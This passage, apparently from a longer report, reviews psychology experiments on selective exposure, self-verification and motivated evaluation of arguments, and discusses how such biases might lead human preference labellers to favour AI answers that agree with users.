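An independent labeller, like an adviser, chooses on someone else's behalf. In *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place* (2005), Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey tested whether advisers look at evidence more evenly than people deciding for themselves.

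Sixty-one students in Munich took part in the first experiment, normally two at a time. One student interviewed the other for a few minutes about gambling, and then they went to separate rooms. The interviewed student, the client, chose between a bottle of champagne and a lottery ticket to take home. The interviewer, now the adviser, chose the present that the client would probably like more. Some advisers only made a recommendation, while others made a decision that the client had to accept. An adviser who matched the client's own preference won both presents.

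Everyone made a provisional choice and then saw sixteen titles covering the advantages and disadvantages of each present. They could ask to read as many as they wanted. In the second experiment, all 60 students were advisers, and wine replaced the champagne. This time Jonas and colleagues told half of them that they would meet the client again and explain their choice, and the other half that they would not.

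| Experiment and role | Supporting titles chosen | Opposing titles chosen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: deciding for oneself | 3.97 | 0.97 | +3.00 |
| 1: recommending | 3.29 | 1.71 | +1.57 |
| 1: deciding for the client | 5.13 | 0.94 | +4.19 |
| 2: recommending, no meeting | 3.20 | 1.67 | +1.53 |
| 2: recommending, then explaining | 2.20 | 1.27 | +0.93 |
| 2: deciding for the client, no meeting | 1.60 | 2.80 | −1.20 |
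| 2: deciding for the client, then explaining | 3.60 | 1.47 | +2.13 |

Advisers who only made a recommendation searched more evenly than people choosing for themselves. This repeated an earlier result by Jonas and Frey, whose participants had played travel agents or friends in a hypothetical decision. But advisers who made a binding decision were strongly biased if they expected to face the client, and preferred the opposing information if they expected never to see the client again.

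Jonas and colleagues conclude that the biased advisers were collecting reasons to give the client. If they had been defending the choice to themselves, the bias should have remained when there was no meeting. Advisers who didn't have to give the client reasons seem to have taken the responsibility seriously and looked for drawbacks. The explanation is plausible, but each group had only 14 to 16 advisers, so the pattern is worth testing with more people.

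This result seems encouraging for independent labelling, because a labeller never meets the user and so resembles the advisers in the no-meeting groups. But a labeller who has to explain choices to a reviewer seems more like an adviser who expects to face the client. The result also bears on the theories' disagreement about justification. Everyone in these experiments had made a provisional choice before searching, and having to explain a binding choice made people more one-sided. That fits the suggestion that justification makes people more committed to a side they have already taken, but the experiments had no comparison group without a provisional choice. Jonas and colleagues suggest asking advisers to justify how they reached a decision rather than the decision itself.

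These experiments differ from labelling in two ways. First, supporting information was whatever supported the adviser's own provisional choice, and the client had stated no view. The experiments therefore show when people check their first impressions, and a labeller's first impression could favour either answer. Second, an adviser succeeded by guessing what the client would like. A labeller who conscientiously tried to guess what the cook would like might well pick the answer that agrees with her.

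### How far the results carry

Of the groups in the meta-analysis, 84 per cent were made up of university students and another 12 per cent of high school students. The median study dates from 1981. Neither the reliance on students nor the age of the studies seems to have inflated the result. The few groups that weren't made up entirely of students showed a larger bias, at 0.66, and more recent studies tended to find larger effects. Hart and colleagues also saw no sign that researchers had left weak results unpublished.

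The moderators are a bigger worry. Experimenters assigned some of them, such as the debate task, at random, but they could not assign people to smoke or to care deeply about an issue. Hart and colleagues also coded many conditions after the fact, sometimes from brief descriptions. Together, the main moderators accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between groups.

Most of these experiments don't show whether people seek support or avoid challenge. Soley quotes Rhine's complaint about a study of smoking, in which smokers gave an article denying the link with lung cancer an average interest rank of 3.44 and non-smokers gave it 8.72. The smokers may have been seeking the article out, or the non-smokers may have been avoiding it. Jonas and colleagues counted choices of supporting and challenging titles separately, and their groups differed mainly in how many supporting titles they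 chose. Online news readers are similarly attracted to stories that support their opinion more than they are put off by stories that challenge it, and they don't abandon a story because it contains something they disagree with.

Some people do avoid messages that threaten a habit. Hart and colleagues cite a review in which about a quarter of eligible people turned down an HIV-prevention programme, and those who rarely used condoms were the most likely to refuse. But if the tendency to seek support is usually stronger than the tendency to avoid challenges, a labeller may favour a response because agreement is pleasant, without feeling much hostility towards one that corrects them. Making corrections gentler would then remove only part of the bias.

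Data from everyday life are harder to interpret. In a 2004 Pew Research Center survey, 34 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats said they regularly watched Fox News, while 19 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats said they regularly watched CNN. Sears and Freedman had argued long before that people's education, religion and surroundings can produce such patterns even if people don't prefer information they agree with. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem by giving everyone the same items to choose from.

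Hillman (2024) notes that divisive information is often deliberately inflammatory, though existing theories predict that people in a neutral or good mood should find it unpleasant. *Miserable But Validated* examines whether people choose it for validation and a sense of belonging. If so, even an unpleasant answer could appeal to a labeller who agrees with it.

Haste matters for paid labellers, but the experiments on it conflict. In a study by Smith and colleagues, people preparing to express their own view showed a larger bias under time pressure (0.99) than without it (0.26). When Fischer and colleagues distracted people who were choosing a limited number of articles, the bias fell from 2.22 to −0.34. Time pressure and distraction differ, however, and neither experiment involved comparing two texts that the participant had already read.

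The effect also varied with how participants recorded their preferences. It was 0.26 when they rated how much they wanted each article, 0.41 when they chose articles and 0.51 when they ranked them. Hart and colleagues suggest that ranking may force a direct comparison, which draws attention to which side each article supports. These figures come from different studies, and only 18 groups used ranking. But a preference label is also a direct comparison, so the ranking studies may be the closest match to labelling.

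## Experiments on choosing feedback about oneself

Most of the experiments on supporting and challenging information dealt with public subjects such as smoking, religion or euthanasia. In a separate line of experiments, people learned, or expected to learn, what somebody thought of their intelligence, sociability or skill at sport. This second group is a better guide to author-labellers who ask an assistant about their own essay or behaviour.

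### Separating the two motives

Both motives lead people who think well of themselves to prefer praise, so the critical experiments include people with low opinions of themselves as well as people with high ones. Researchers first measure participants' self-views, then offer them favourable and unfavourable feedback.

Kwang and Swann collected the studies that did this and calculated two correlations for each. The first, the self-enhancement effect, is how much people favour positive feedback on average. The second, the self-verification effect, is how much more strongly people with positive self-views favour it than people with negative self-views do. A correlation of 0.18 is about as large as the average preference for supporting information in the selective exposure experiments.

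People can prefer praise and also prefer feedback that confirms their self-view (the verification effect). Suppose 80 per cent of students who like their essays choose praise, as do 55 per cent of students who dislike theirs. Self-view affects the choice, but most of the self-critical students still choose praise. A verification effect therefore shows only that self-critical people want praise less than others do, not that they want criticism.

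| Type of response | Studies | Self-enhancement (*r*) | Self-verification (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reactions, such as judging accuracy | 38 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Emotional reactions | 25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Feedback seeking | 19 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Relationship quality, rejection likely | 10 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Relationship quality, rejection unlikely | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Kwang and Swann report every difference in this table as statistically significant, but their confidence intervals are much too narrow because they treat each participant as a separate study. If each study counts once, the differences for emotional reactions and relationships still look real, but the difference for cognitive reactions becomes doubtful, and the small difference for feedback seeking could easily be due to chance.

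### Judging accuracy and feeling good

Developers often ask labellers to prefer the more accurate answer, so findings on how people judge the accuracy of feedback are relevant. Kwang and Swann report that self-enhancement was significantly stronger than self-verification in these judgments, but the averages they give are 0.31 for enhancement and 0.33 for verification. The test seems to include four studies that the averages leave out. With those studies included, the averages are 0.27 for enhancement and 0.20 for verification. There was a reason to drop the largest of the four, because it asked how useful feedback would be for self-improvement, not how accurate it was. Without the four studies, the two motives are about equally strong.

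Seih, Buhrmester and colleagues (2013), in *Do people want to be flattered or understood?*, studied accuracy judgments by workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers are probably more like paid labellers than students are. They asked 108 Americans and 108 Indians to complete a questionnaire about their sociability and imagine that two people had read it. The workers then rated the accuracy of one favourable and one unfavourable comment. Those who thought themselves unsociable rated the unfavourable comment as more accurate, although the favourable one had the higher average rating, 6.75 against 5.88 on an 11-point scale.

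In a second experiment, students in the United States and Taiwan believed that other participants had really evaluated them. The average gap grew to 7.02 against 3.19. Self-views still mattered, but Americans with a low opinion of their social skills now readily accepted the favourable evaluation. Seih and colleagues suspect the format was responsible, because the second experiment used numerical ratings and the first used sentences, which left more room for interpretation. The students also had more reason to care about an evaluation they thought was real.

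Praise has a clearer advantage when people report how feedback makes them feel. In *Consistency over flattery*, Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues examined whether such reports capture people's full reaction. Students at Berkeley and Harvard gave a speech to two interviewers, who followed a script and either smiled and praised them or frowned and criticised them. The criticised students reported feeling worse, whatever their self-esteem. But criticism raised blood pressure more in students with high self-esteem than in those with low self-esteem. In students with low self-esteem, praise raised it slightly more than criticism did, though that difference was only marginally significant.

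Self-critical people may therefore find praise more stressful than they admit or notice. A preference label would record only what they report. This limitation matters most when the instructions are to judge how happy each answer would make the user.

### Choosing feedback and rating it

In some feedback-seeking studies, participants chose which feedback to see, while in others they rated how much they wanted each piece. Kwang and Swann found that verification was stronger than enhancement when people chose (0.32 against 0.18), but weaker when they rated (0.27 against 0.41).

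The published 0.18 appears to be a mistake, because the six studies of feedback choice in the paper average 0.11 and the test of the difference implies the same figure. That average depends on a single experiment by Sedikides with an effect of 0.50, since the other five average roughly zero. The figure for ratings also depends heavily on one study, whose enhancement effect was 0.90. Without that study, the two effects are close, with enhancement dropping to 0.33 and verification rising slightly to 0.28.

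The evidence that people choose confirming feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence that they rate flattering feedback more highly. However, the two measures were used in different studies, so some other difference between the studies may explain the contrast. Perhaps people consider which feedback fits them when they have to choose, whereas a rating allows them to express that praise would be nice.

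Because a preference label is also a choice, these experiments suggest that self-critical labellers comparing feedback on their own work will often pick the answer that agrees with their low opinion of themselves. But participants usually chose feedback before seeing it, whereas a labeller has read the praise and may already be enjoying it.

### The computer that analysed personality

The experiments by Swann and colleagues show more concretely what feedback people choose. Kwang and Swann classify two of them as rating studies, although participants in both picked the questions they wanted answered.

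In the first experiment, women at the University of Texas came to try out a computer program that supposedly analysed personality. Each rated herself on intelligence, sport, attractiveness, art and music, and social skill. The experimenter typed her ratings into the computer, which appeared to process them. The participant then ranked the five attributes by how much she wanted to hear about each. For each attribute, she also chose two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three of the six invited good news, such as what her greatest intellectual strength was, and three invited bad news, such as why she might have problems at university.

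The main analysis covered the 20 women who rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another.

| | Best attribute | Worst attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked first for feedback | 50% | 5% |
| Ranked last for feedback | 5% | 55% |
| Favourable questions chosen (out of 2) | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| Unfavourable questions chosen (out of 2) | 0.70 | 1.25 |

The women mostly wanted to hear about their strengths. When asking about a weakness, they sought more unfavorable feedback than favorable. Overall self-esteem did not reliably affect which questions they chose.

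Choosing questions resembles labelling more closely than ranking attributes does, because a prompt normally fixes the subject. If a novelist asks whether her dialogue is wooden, both answers she compares will be about her dialogue. The wish to hear about one's strengths may act earlier, when users decide what to ask. Author-labellers might then write more prompts about work they are proud of, and on those prompts both confirming motives favour praise.

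The samples were very small. The preference for bad news about a weakness just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), and it disappeared when the researchers included all 42 women, many of whom did not think badly even of their worst attribute. In the third experiment, 26 students chose between fictitious evaluators. Sixteen preferred someone who had criticised their worst attribute, and ten preferred someone who had praised it. This result alone is weak evidence, but Swann (2005), in *The self and identity negotiation*, counts over a dozen replications of the finding that people with negative self-views seek unfavourable feedback.

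None of the three experiments established whether participants were actually bad at sport or art, so they show a preference for feedback that agrees with the self-view, but not agreement bias. Participants may have preferred this feedback simply because they believed their self-views. Bosson and Swann (1999), in *Self-Liking, Self-Competence, and the Quest for Self-Verification*, found that perceived accuracy appeared to explain the link between people's self-views and the feedback they chose. Someone who thinks his essay is bad picks the critical answer because it looks right to him.

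That makes it hard to tell self-verification from an ordinary factual error by the author-labeller. If he is mistaken, a favourable answer might change his mind by pointing to specific passages that work.

### How sure people are of themselves

Self-verification theory predicts that people seek confirmation mainly for self-views they hold firmly. Swann and Pelham tested this outside the laboratory in *Who Wants Out When the Going Gets Good?* (2002), a study of college roommates. Only students who were certain of a self-view, or who considered it important, preferred roommates who confirmed it. This may be why Kwang and Swann found a verification effect of just 0.13 across the whole study.

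*Self-certainty* (DeMarree, Petty and Briñol, 2007) reviews several related experiments. Marecek and Mettee found that people with low self-esteem avoided success that would reflect well on their abilities, but only if they were certain of their low opinion of themselves. Swann and Ely had people who considered themselves introverted or extraverted talk to a partner who expected them to be one or the other. People who were certain of their self-view behaved in line with it whatever the partner expected, while those who were uncertain behaved more as the partner expected if the partner was sure of that expectation.

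Most of this research measured people's certainty about themselves rather than changing it, so those who were more certain may also have differed in other ways. Setterlund and Niedenthal tried to raise certainty by asking some participants to describe times when they had acted in keeping with their own traits. Other participants described times when they had shown the opposite traits. Only the first group then preferred restaurants whose typical customers resembled themselves. This result is consistent with the feedback research, though choosing a restaurant is very different from choosing feedback.

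In many selective exposure experiments, confidence in a belief seems to reduce bias on average. For beliefs about oneself, however, the evidence favours self-verification theory, which predicts that people prefer confirming feedback more strongly when they are more certain of the belief. DeMarree and colleagues add that certainty should matter most when people think carefully, so it may predict little about labellers who rush.

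People who are certain of a self-view can also reject an exaggerated version of it. Swann, Pelham and Chidester asked leading questions that assumed a more extreme version of participants' self-views. The more certain participants resisted and shifted in the opposite direction. A manager who is sure she is good at her job might therefore prefer an answer that says so to one that calls her an exceptional leader. If so, her labels would reward agreement but not the most extravagant flattery.

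### When criticism might mean rejection

People's preference for feedback that confirms their view of themselves reverses when a negative evaluator might reject them. In one of two experiments by Rudich and Vallacher, 47 people chose between evaluators, and Kwang and Swann calculate effects of 0.36 for verification and 0.06 for enhancement. In the other, 50 people had reason to think that the negative evaluator would reject them, and the effects were −0.62 for verification and 0.60 for enhancement. The negative verification effect means that people with low opinions of themselves favoured the positive evaluator even more strongly than other people did.

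A study of couples by Swann, De La Ronde and Hixon found a similar pattern. Dating people felt closer to partners who thought well of them, regardless of their self-views, while married people felt closer to partners who saw them as they saw themselves. Kwang and Swann suggest that criticism from someone still deciding whether to stay is a warning of rejection, but that a spouse's criticism can show understanding. They judged which studies of couples involved a high risk of rejection from the type of relationship and the qualities concerned, and did not measure whether anyone feared being left.

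The supposed evaluator in the personality experiment was a computer, which gives some indirect support to the expectation that an assistant poses little risk of this kind. Swann and colleagues worried that people might not ask a real partner for criticism for fear of alienating them, so they repeated the study with college roommates and found the same pattern. Participants who asked for more favourable feedback had roommates who were keener to go on living with them, so asking a person for criticism may carry a social risk that asking a computer does not.

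The comparison is limited because the 1989 computer produced an analysis but didn't talk with anyone. Some users may come to treat a chatbot as a friend whose good opinion they could lose, and they might then want its praise even if they didn't believe it.

### The case for self-enhancement

In *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004) argue that the motives to raise and protect a good opinion of oneself are more powerful than self-verification or self-assessment. Much of their case rests on experiments by Sedikides in which people chose questions to ask themselves about their own traits. The questions differed in how diagnostic, or informative, the answers would be. People chose more diagnostic questions about their central positive traits than about their central negative ones. They were also more likely to confirm that they had the positive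 traits than the negative ones.

Kwang and Swann object that five of the six experiments did not measure what participants already thought of themselves, though Sedikides acknowledged that a fair test of self-verification requires this. In the sixth, the two effects were nearly equal, at 0.50 for enhancement and 0.46 for verification. The objection is good, but Swann founded self-verification theory and has a stake in the dispute. Some of the judgments about which studies to exclude also helped his side, as they did for accuracy.

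For labelling, the dispute matters mainly for the minority of people who underrate their work, and here the experiments on actual choices favour self-verification.

Kwang and Swann left self-assessment out of their comparison because they found far fewer studies of it. Sedikides's results suggest that people want informative answers, but want them more when the news is likely to be good. People also try harder to confirm the self-views they are certain of. Swann and colleagues argue that if people sought feedback mainly to reduce uncertainty, they would seek it most where they are unsure of themselves.

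### Asking for feedback at work

Employees have practical reasons to find out how they are doing. In *How are we doing after 30 years?*, Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015) combined results from 69 articles on how often people seek feedback at work. Their results show what leads people to ask for feedback, but not whether they want praise or correction, because they excluded studies of which kind of feedback people prefer.

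Employees who thought feedback was valuable sought more of it, with a correlation of 0.44 after correction for measurement error. Uncertain employees asked for feedback slightly less often (−0.12), although researchers had long assumed that employees ask for it to reduce uncertainty. Employees who were unclear about their role asked no more or less than others (0.00), and self-esteem was almost unrelated to asking (0.04). These correlations can't establish causes, and only three studies measured uncertainty, but they don't support the idea that people will look for the truth simply because they are unsure.

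Employees who had received more negative feedback sought more feedback. The size of the relationship is unclear because Anseel and colleagues give 0.46 in the text but 0.26 in the main table of results. The lower figure is the average of three studies, while the higher one matches a single study of direct requests for feedback.

Employees who saw more drawbacks to seeking feedback, such as looking incompetent, asked colleagues directly less often (−0.25) but watched for clues about how they were doing about as often as others did (−0.01). Asking an assistant in private may be more like watching for clues, because no colleague learns that the user asked. Author-labellers might therefore show an assistant weak drafts and doubtful decisions that they would hide from a manager, although paid labellers who know that the company will read the conversation may be more guarded.

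## Experiments on judging arguments one has already read

A labeller has already read both steak answers, so the experiments in which people picked titles from a list test only part of what could bias her. In other experiments, everyone reads the same evidence or arguments on both sides and then rates how good each item is, which is much closer to giving a preference label. Someone may willingly open an article against her view and still decide, after reading it, that it is badly argued.

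### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 1979, when Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same mixed evidence. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the procedure and repeats it. The original researchers chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents from 151 Stanford students who had answered a survey. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared states and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so neither side had the better method overall.

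Students first saw a study's result, then a description of its method along with some criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock ran the same procedure online in 2014 with 50 supporters and 68 opponents.

| Rating | Supporters: study finding deterrence | Supporters: study finding none | Opponents: study finding deterrence | Opponents: study finding none |
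|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well conducted, 1979 | 1.5 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Convincing, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Well conducted, 2014 | 4.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| Convincing, 2014 | 4.0 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

If these people had been labellers choosing the better study, the average supporter and the average opponent would have given opposite labels in both decades.

Lord and his colleagues also asked students how their views had changed, and concluded that mixed evidence had driven the two sides further apart. That conclusion has held up less well than the ratings. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found substantial bias in how people judged essays, as well as polarisation when people reported their own change of attitude on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation happens, but not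 often. Guess and Coppock object mainly that the 1979 experiment had no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence, people moved in the direction of what they had read. Each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among people with extreme attitudes, and by slightly less among everyone else.

People can therefore call an argument weak and still be swayed by it. The cook might be a little less sure about searing after reading the answer that corrects her, yet mark the answer that agrees with her as better. Her label would reflect her biased rating but not her change of mind.

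Among the 1979 students, opponents of the death penalty reported believing in deterrence slightly more (0.7) after seeing only the result of the study that found deterrence, but less (−1.0) after reading about its method and the criticisms. The replication found the same reversal, from 0.2 to −1.3. Opponents apparently used the objections they found in the extra text. Labelers may likewise choose a correcting answer less often when it admits the limits of its evidence, even though admitting them may make it more honest.

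### Guns and affirmative action

*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments, with 126 and 136 politics students. Each student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the arguments from interest groups and party platforms and edited them to similar length and complexity. They repeatedly told students to set their feelings aside and rate the arguments fairly.

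To measure bias, Taber and Lodge subtracted each student's ratings of the arguments against from their ratings of the arguments in favour, then tested how strongly the result depended on the student's prior attitude. They rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 would mean attitude made no difference. A slope of 0.4 means going from complete opposition to complete support shifts the balance of ratings by 40 per cent of its possible range.

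| Issue and experiment | Everyone | Least knowledgeable third | Most knowledgeable third | Weakest attitudes | Strongest attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action, 1 | 0.42 | −0.23* | 0.67 | 0.08* | 0.65 |
| Affirmative action, 2 | 0.38 | 0.26* | 0.51 | 0.05* | 0.49 |
| Gun control, 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gun control, 2 | 0.33 | 0.10* | 0.48 | 0.26* | 0.29 |

*Not reliably different from zero.

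Taber and Lodge conclude that the bias belongs mainly to people who know a lot about politics or feel strongly about the issue. Their figures for affirmative action support this well, but their figures for gun control don't, at least for strength of feeling, and in the first experiment the least knowledgeable students were as biased as the most knowledgeable. Strength of feeling and knowledge probably do affect the size of the bias, but this isn't established, because each of these subgroups had only 17 to 24 people.

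Knowledge could increase bias because it gives people more material for counterarguments. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, and spend the time trying to refute them. Taber and Lodge secretly timed their students and found the same tendency. The average difference was only a second or two, but it was four to seven seconds among students with more knowledge or stronger attitudes. Students also listed many more thoughts about arguments they opposed than about ones they agreed with, and nearly all their thoughts about the opposing arguments were hostile. Students with little knowledge and weak attitudes spent longer on the arguments they agreed with.

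These students answered 17 questions testing general political knowledge, such as how much of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto, but nobody tested what they knew about gun violence. Someone who has read the research on an issue may behave differently. Skill with numbers does not clearly increase bias either. McKenna and Dunning (2024) tested whether statistical experts use their expertise selectively to reach the conclusions they prefer. After three studies with 2,799 participants, they favored a different explanation, though in two of the studies people read gun-control data more accurately when it suited their politics.

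The basic finding has been easier to reproduce than the factors thought to strengthen or weaken it. Dickinson (2022), in *Political ideology, mood response, and the confirmation bias*, repeated the gun-control task with 611 American liberals and conservatives and again found bias in their ratings. Arguments from the other side also worsened people's moods, and some evidence linked worse moods to more bias, though the link was stronger in some tasks than in others. Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, found that partisans accepted welcome and unwelcome information alike when the material didn't provoke an emotional reaction. Raters may therefore be more likely to reject a correction that sounds contemptuous than one that calmly explains the error.

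All these experiments measure a bias towards the judge's own view. In preference labels, this can amount to agreement bias only when the labeller shares the user's view. An independent labeller who disagrees with the user may instead reward a weak correction.

### A balanced search and a biased reading

The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments rated arguments on one of the two issues and chose which arguments to read on the other. The most knowledgeable took 70 to 75 per cent of their arguments from groups on their own side, so on politics the same people were biased both in choosing arguments and in judging them. In *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi found that people were biased in judging information but not in choosing it.

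Their participants considered buying things such as a camera, a hotel stay or a laptop. They read a description, moved a slider to show which way they were leaning, and then chose customer reviews to read. In the third experiment, 60 online workers picked posts about a laptop from friendly and hostile websites. Before deciding, those leaning towards buying took 38 per cent of their posts from the friendly sites, and those leaning against took 36 per cent. After deciding, the figures were 57 and 30 per cent respectively.

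The workers' reading was biased both before and after the decision. A separate group of 50 people rated every post without having to make a decision. Compared with that group's ratings, the workers' ratings favored their own leaning by about six points on a 100-point scale before the decision and four points afterwards, though the drop could be due to chance. In the two earlier experiments, which tested only the period before the decision, the bias was just under four points. Participants in all three experiments tended to call both biased searching and biased interpretation undesirable. The researchers suggest that people notice when they search one-sidedly but not when they read one-sidedly.

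These shifts are small, but they appeared even though participants had no pride at stake in an unnamed laptop and had formed their leaning only minutes earlier. The labeller who has never thought about steak may likewise start to favour whichever answer impresses her first and then read the other less generously. This would produce agreement bias only if agreeing answers tended to make a better first impression, but it could turn a slight initial advantage into a reliable one.

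### When doubt is reasonable

These ratings don't prove that anyone judged badly. If a stranger tells a chemist that water is an element, the chemist is right to doubt the stranger. Critics of the research on motivated reasoning argue that people who rate unwelcome evidence lower may also have good reason to doubt it.

Suppose the cook is 90 per cent sure that searing seals in juices, and reads an explanation from a source she thinks is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, or worthless, meaning right half the time. She should expect a reliable source to contradict her 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and a worthless one 50 per cent of the time. The probability that the source is reliable therefore falls from 50 per cent to 26 per cent if it contradicts her (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.50)), and rises to 62 per cent if it agrees.

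She applies the rules of probability correctly and wants only the truth, yet she rates the same source far higher when it agrees with her. When it contradicts her, her belief about searing still falls from 90 to 79 per cent. Guess and Coppock found the same pattern on the death penalty, where people rated opposing evidence as poor but still moved towards it.

*The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviews research on climate change and concludes that the evidence fits two explanations equally well. People may reject what they don't like, or they may want accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand) argues that the standard experimental designs often can't distinguish between the two. Showing that people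 didn't change their minds doesn't establish that they rejected evidence because they disliked it, either. *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* (Cultural Cognition Project) points out that they may have weighed the new evidence fairly and kept their view because they had strong grounds for it, or may have heard the same arguments many times before.

Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, accepts that prior beliefs may properly affect whether someone believes a study's conclusion. But they should not affect narrower judgments, such as whether the sample was large enough or whether the murder rate is a good measure of violent crime, because the answers don't depend on how the results came out. Someone who judges evidence by a belief and then cites that evidence to support the belief will also have trouble discovering a mistake.

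Even where the cook's doubts about the correcting answer are perfectly reasonable given what she believes, her label will still reward a falsehood.

### Separating wishes from beliefs

One way around the problem is to give people a stake in a conclusion about which they have no settled opinion. Ditto and Lopez did this in 1992 with a fake medical test. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reports that participants put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some expected the strip to turn green if they had the deficiency, and others if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, and whether it was good news for them depended on chance.

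Participants for whom the unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept that the test had finished, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate. Because the researchers assigned the meanings at random, the two groups shouldn't have differed in what they already knew about the enzyme. A defender of the rational account can still reply that most people expect to be healthy, so the bad result was also more surprising.

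Celniker ran four experiments, with 4,010 participants in total, in which one group rated the quality of a study's methods before seeing its results and the other group rated the same methods afterwards. The studies they rated covered questions such as whether capital punishment reduces murder and whether trigger warnings reduce anxiety. The results could not bias the first group's ratings, so those ratings served as a benchmark for people with similar views in the second group. In every experiment, prior views influenced ratings more among people who knew the results. They mainly marked down studies with unwelcome results, and marked up studies with welcome results much less.

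That comparison alone doesn't quite rule out the rational account, because the cook in the calculation above also changes her estimate of a source once she knows its conclusion. The published version, *Of preferences and priors* (2024), also found that people's preferences about a policy biased their ratings independently of their beliefs about whether it worked, which is harder for the rational account to explain. If someone is only asking what is true, how much she likes capital punishment should not affect her ratings after controlling for her belief about its effects. A questionnaire measures such beliefs imperfectly, so some of the apparent effect of preference may come from beliefs it missed. Even so, this is the best evidence here that wanting a conclusion affects how people grade the case for it. It is equally good evidence that beliefs have an effect of their own, so removing the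 wish for confirmation would leave part of the bias in place.

### Paying people to be right

Paying people for accuracy should change their answers little if they sincerely believe them, but people who are only giving the answer they like should drop it once it costs them money. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* by asking Americans questions on which the parties tend to disagree, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. In *You Cannot Be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found that paying for correct answers, or simply asking people to be accurate, also reduced partisan bias in answers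 about the economy.

The payment for "don't know" is more relevant to labelling. Many respondents evidently had no firm belief and gave the answer that suited their side. A labeller who must choose between two steak answers without knowing which is right is in much the same position.

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the judging of texts. Across four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to judge political headlines correctly reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent, mainly by making them readier to believe true headlines that favoured the other party. Paying people instead to identify headlines that their political allies would like made their judgments less accurate. Asking labellers how happy an answer would make the user gives them a task of this second kind.

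Paying people for correct answers helps much less when their mistakes come from poor reasoning. For *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi very large rewards for solving problems that commonly mislead people, such as estimating a probability while taking into account how rare the event is. The students took 40 per cent longer and did barely better. They had no favourite answer to give up, and they did not find a better method by trying harder.

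Payment therefore seems to help people who know the truth, or know that they don't know it, but have another reason for the answer they give. It would not help a cook who is certain about searing. Unlike smokers' stake in whether cigarettes cause cancer, a bonus for accuracy doesn't make one answer more welcome than the other. But someone has to know the correct answer to pay the bonus, which limits its use in labelling.

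### Explaining a judgment to someone else

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on whether having to justify a judgment makes people fairer or more stubborn, a question on which theories differed. It can do either, depending on the audience and the timing. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and is more interested in how they reached the judgment than in what it was. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards that view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said.

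In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case. Those who saw the incriminating facts first were more inclined to think the defendant guilty than those who saw them last. Telling people before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this effect, but telling them afterward did not.

Taber and Lodge's students knew they would have to explain the controversy to other students, but their ratings were still biased. The study had no comparison group that didn't expect to do this, so we can't tell whether the ratings would have been more biased without that expectation. The students had also formed opinions about guns and affirmative action long before the experiment, so the warning may have come too late to reduce the bias.

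An author-labeller who believes what she wrote is in the same position, because she took a side when she wrote the prompt. An independent labeller with no view on searing can still get the warning in time, though it should help most if he doesn't know which answer the reviewer would prefer.

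## Experiments in which people rate agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

The older experiments used speeches, articles and invented studies. In 2025, researchers began testing whether people prefer an AI assistant that agrees with them. They instruct one version of a chatbot to take the user's side and another to stay neutral or push back, assign each person to talk to one version, and ask what they thought of it.

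### Advice about a quarrel

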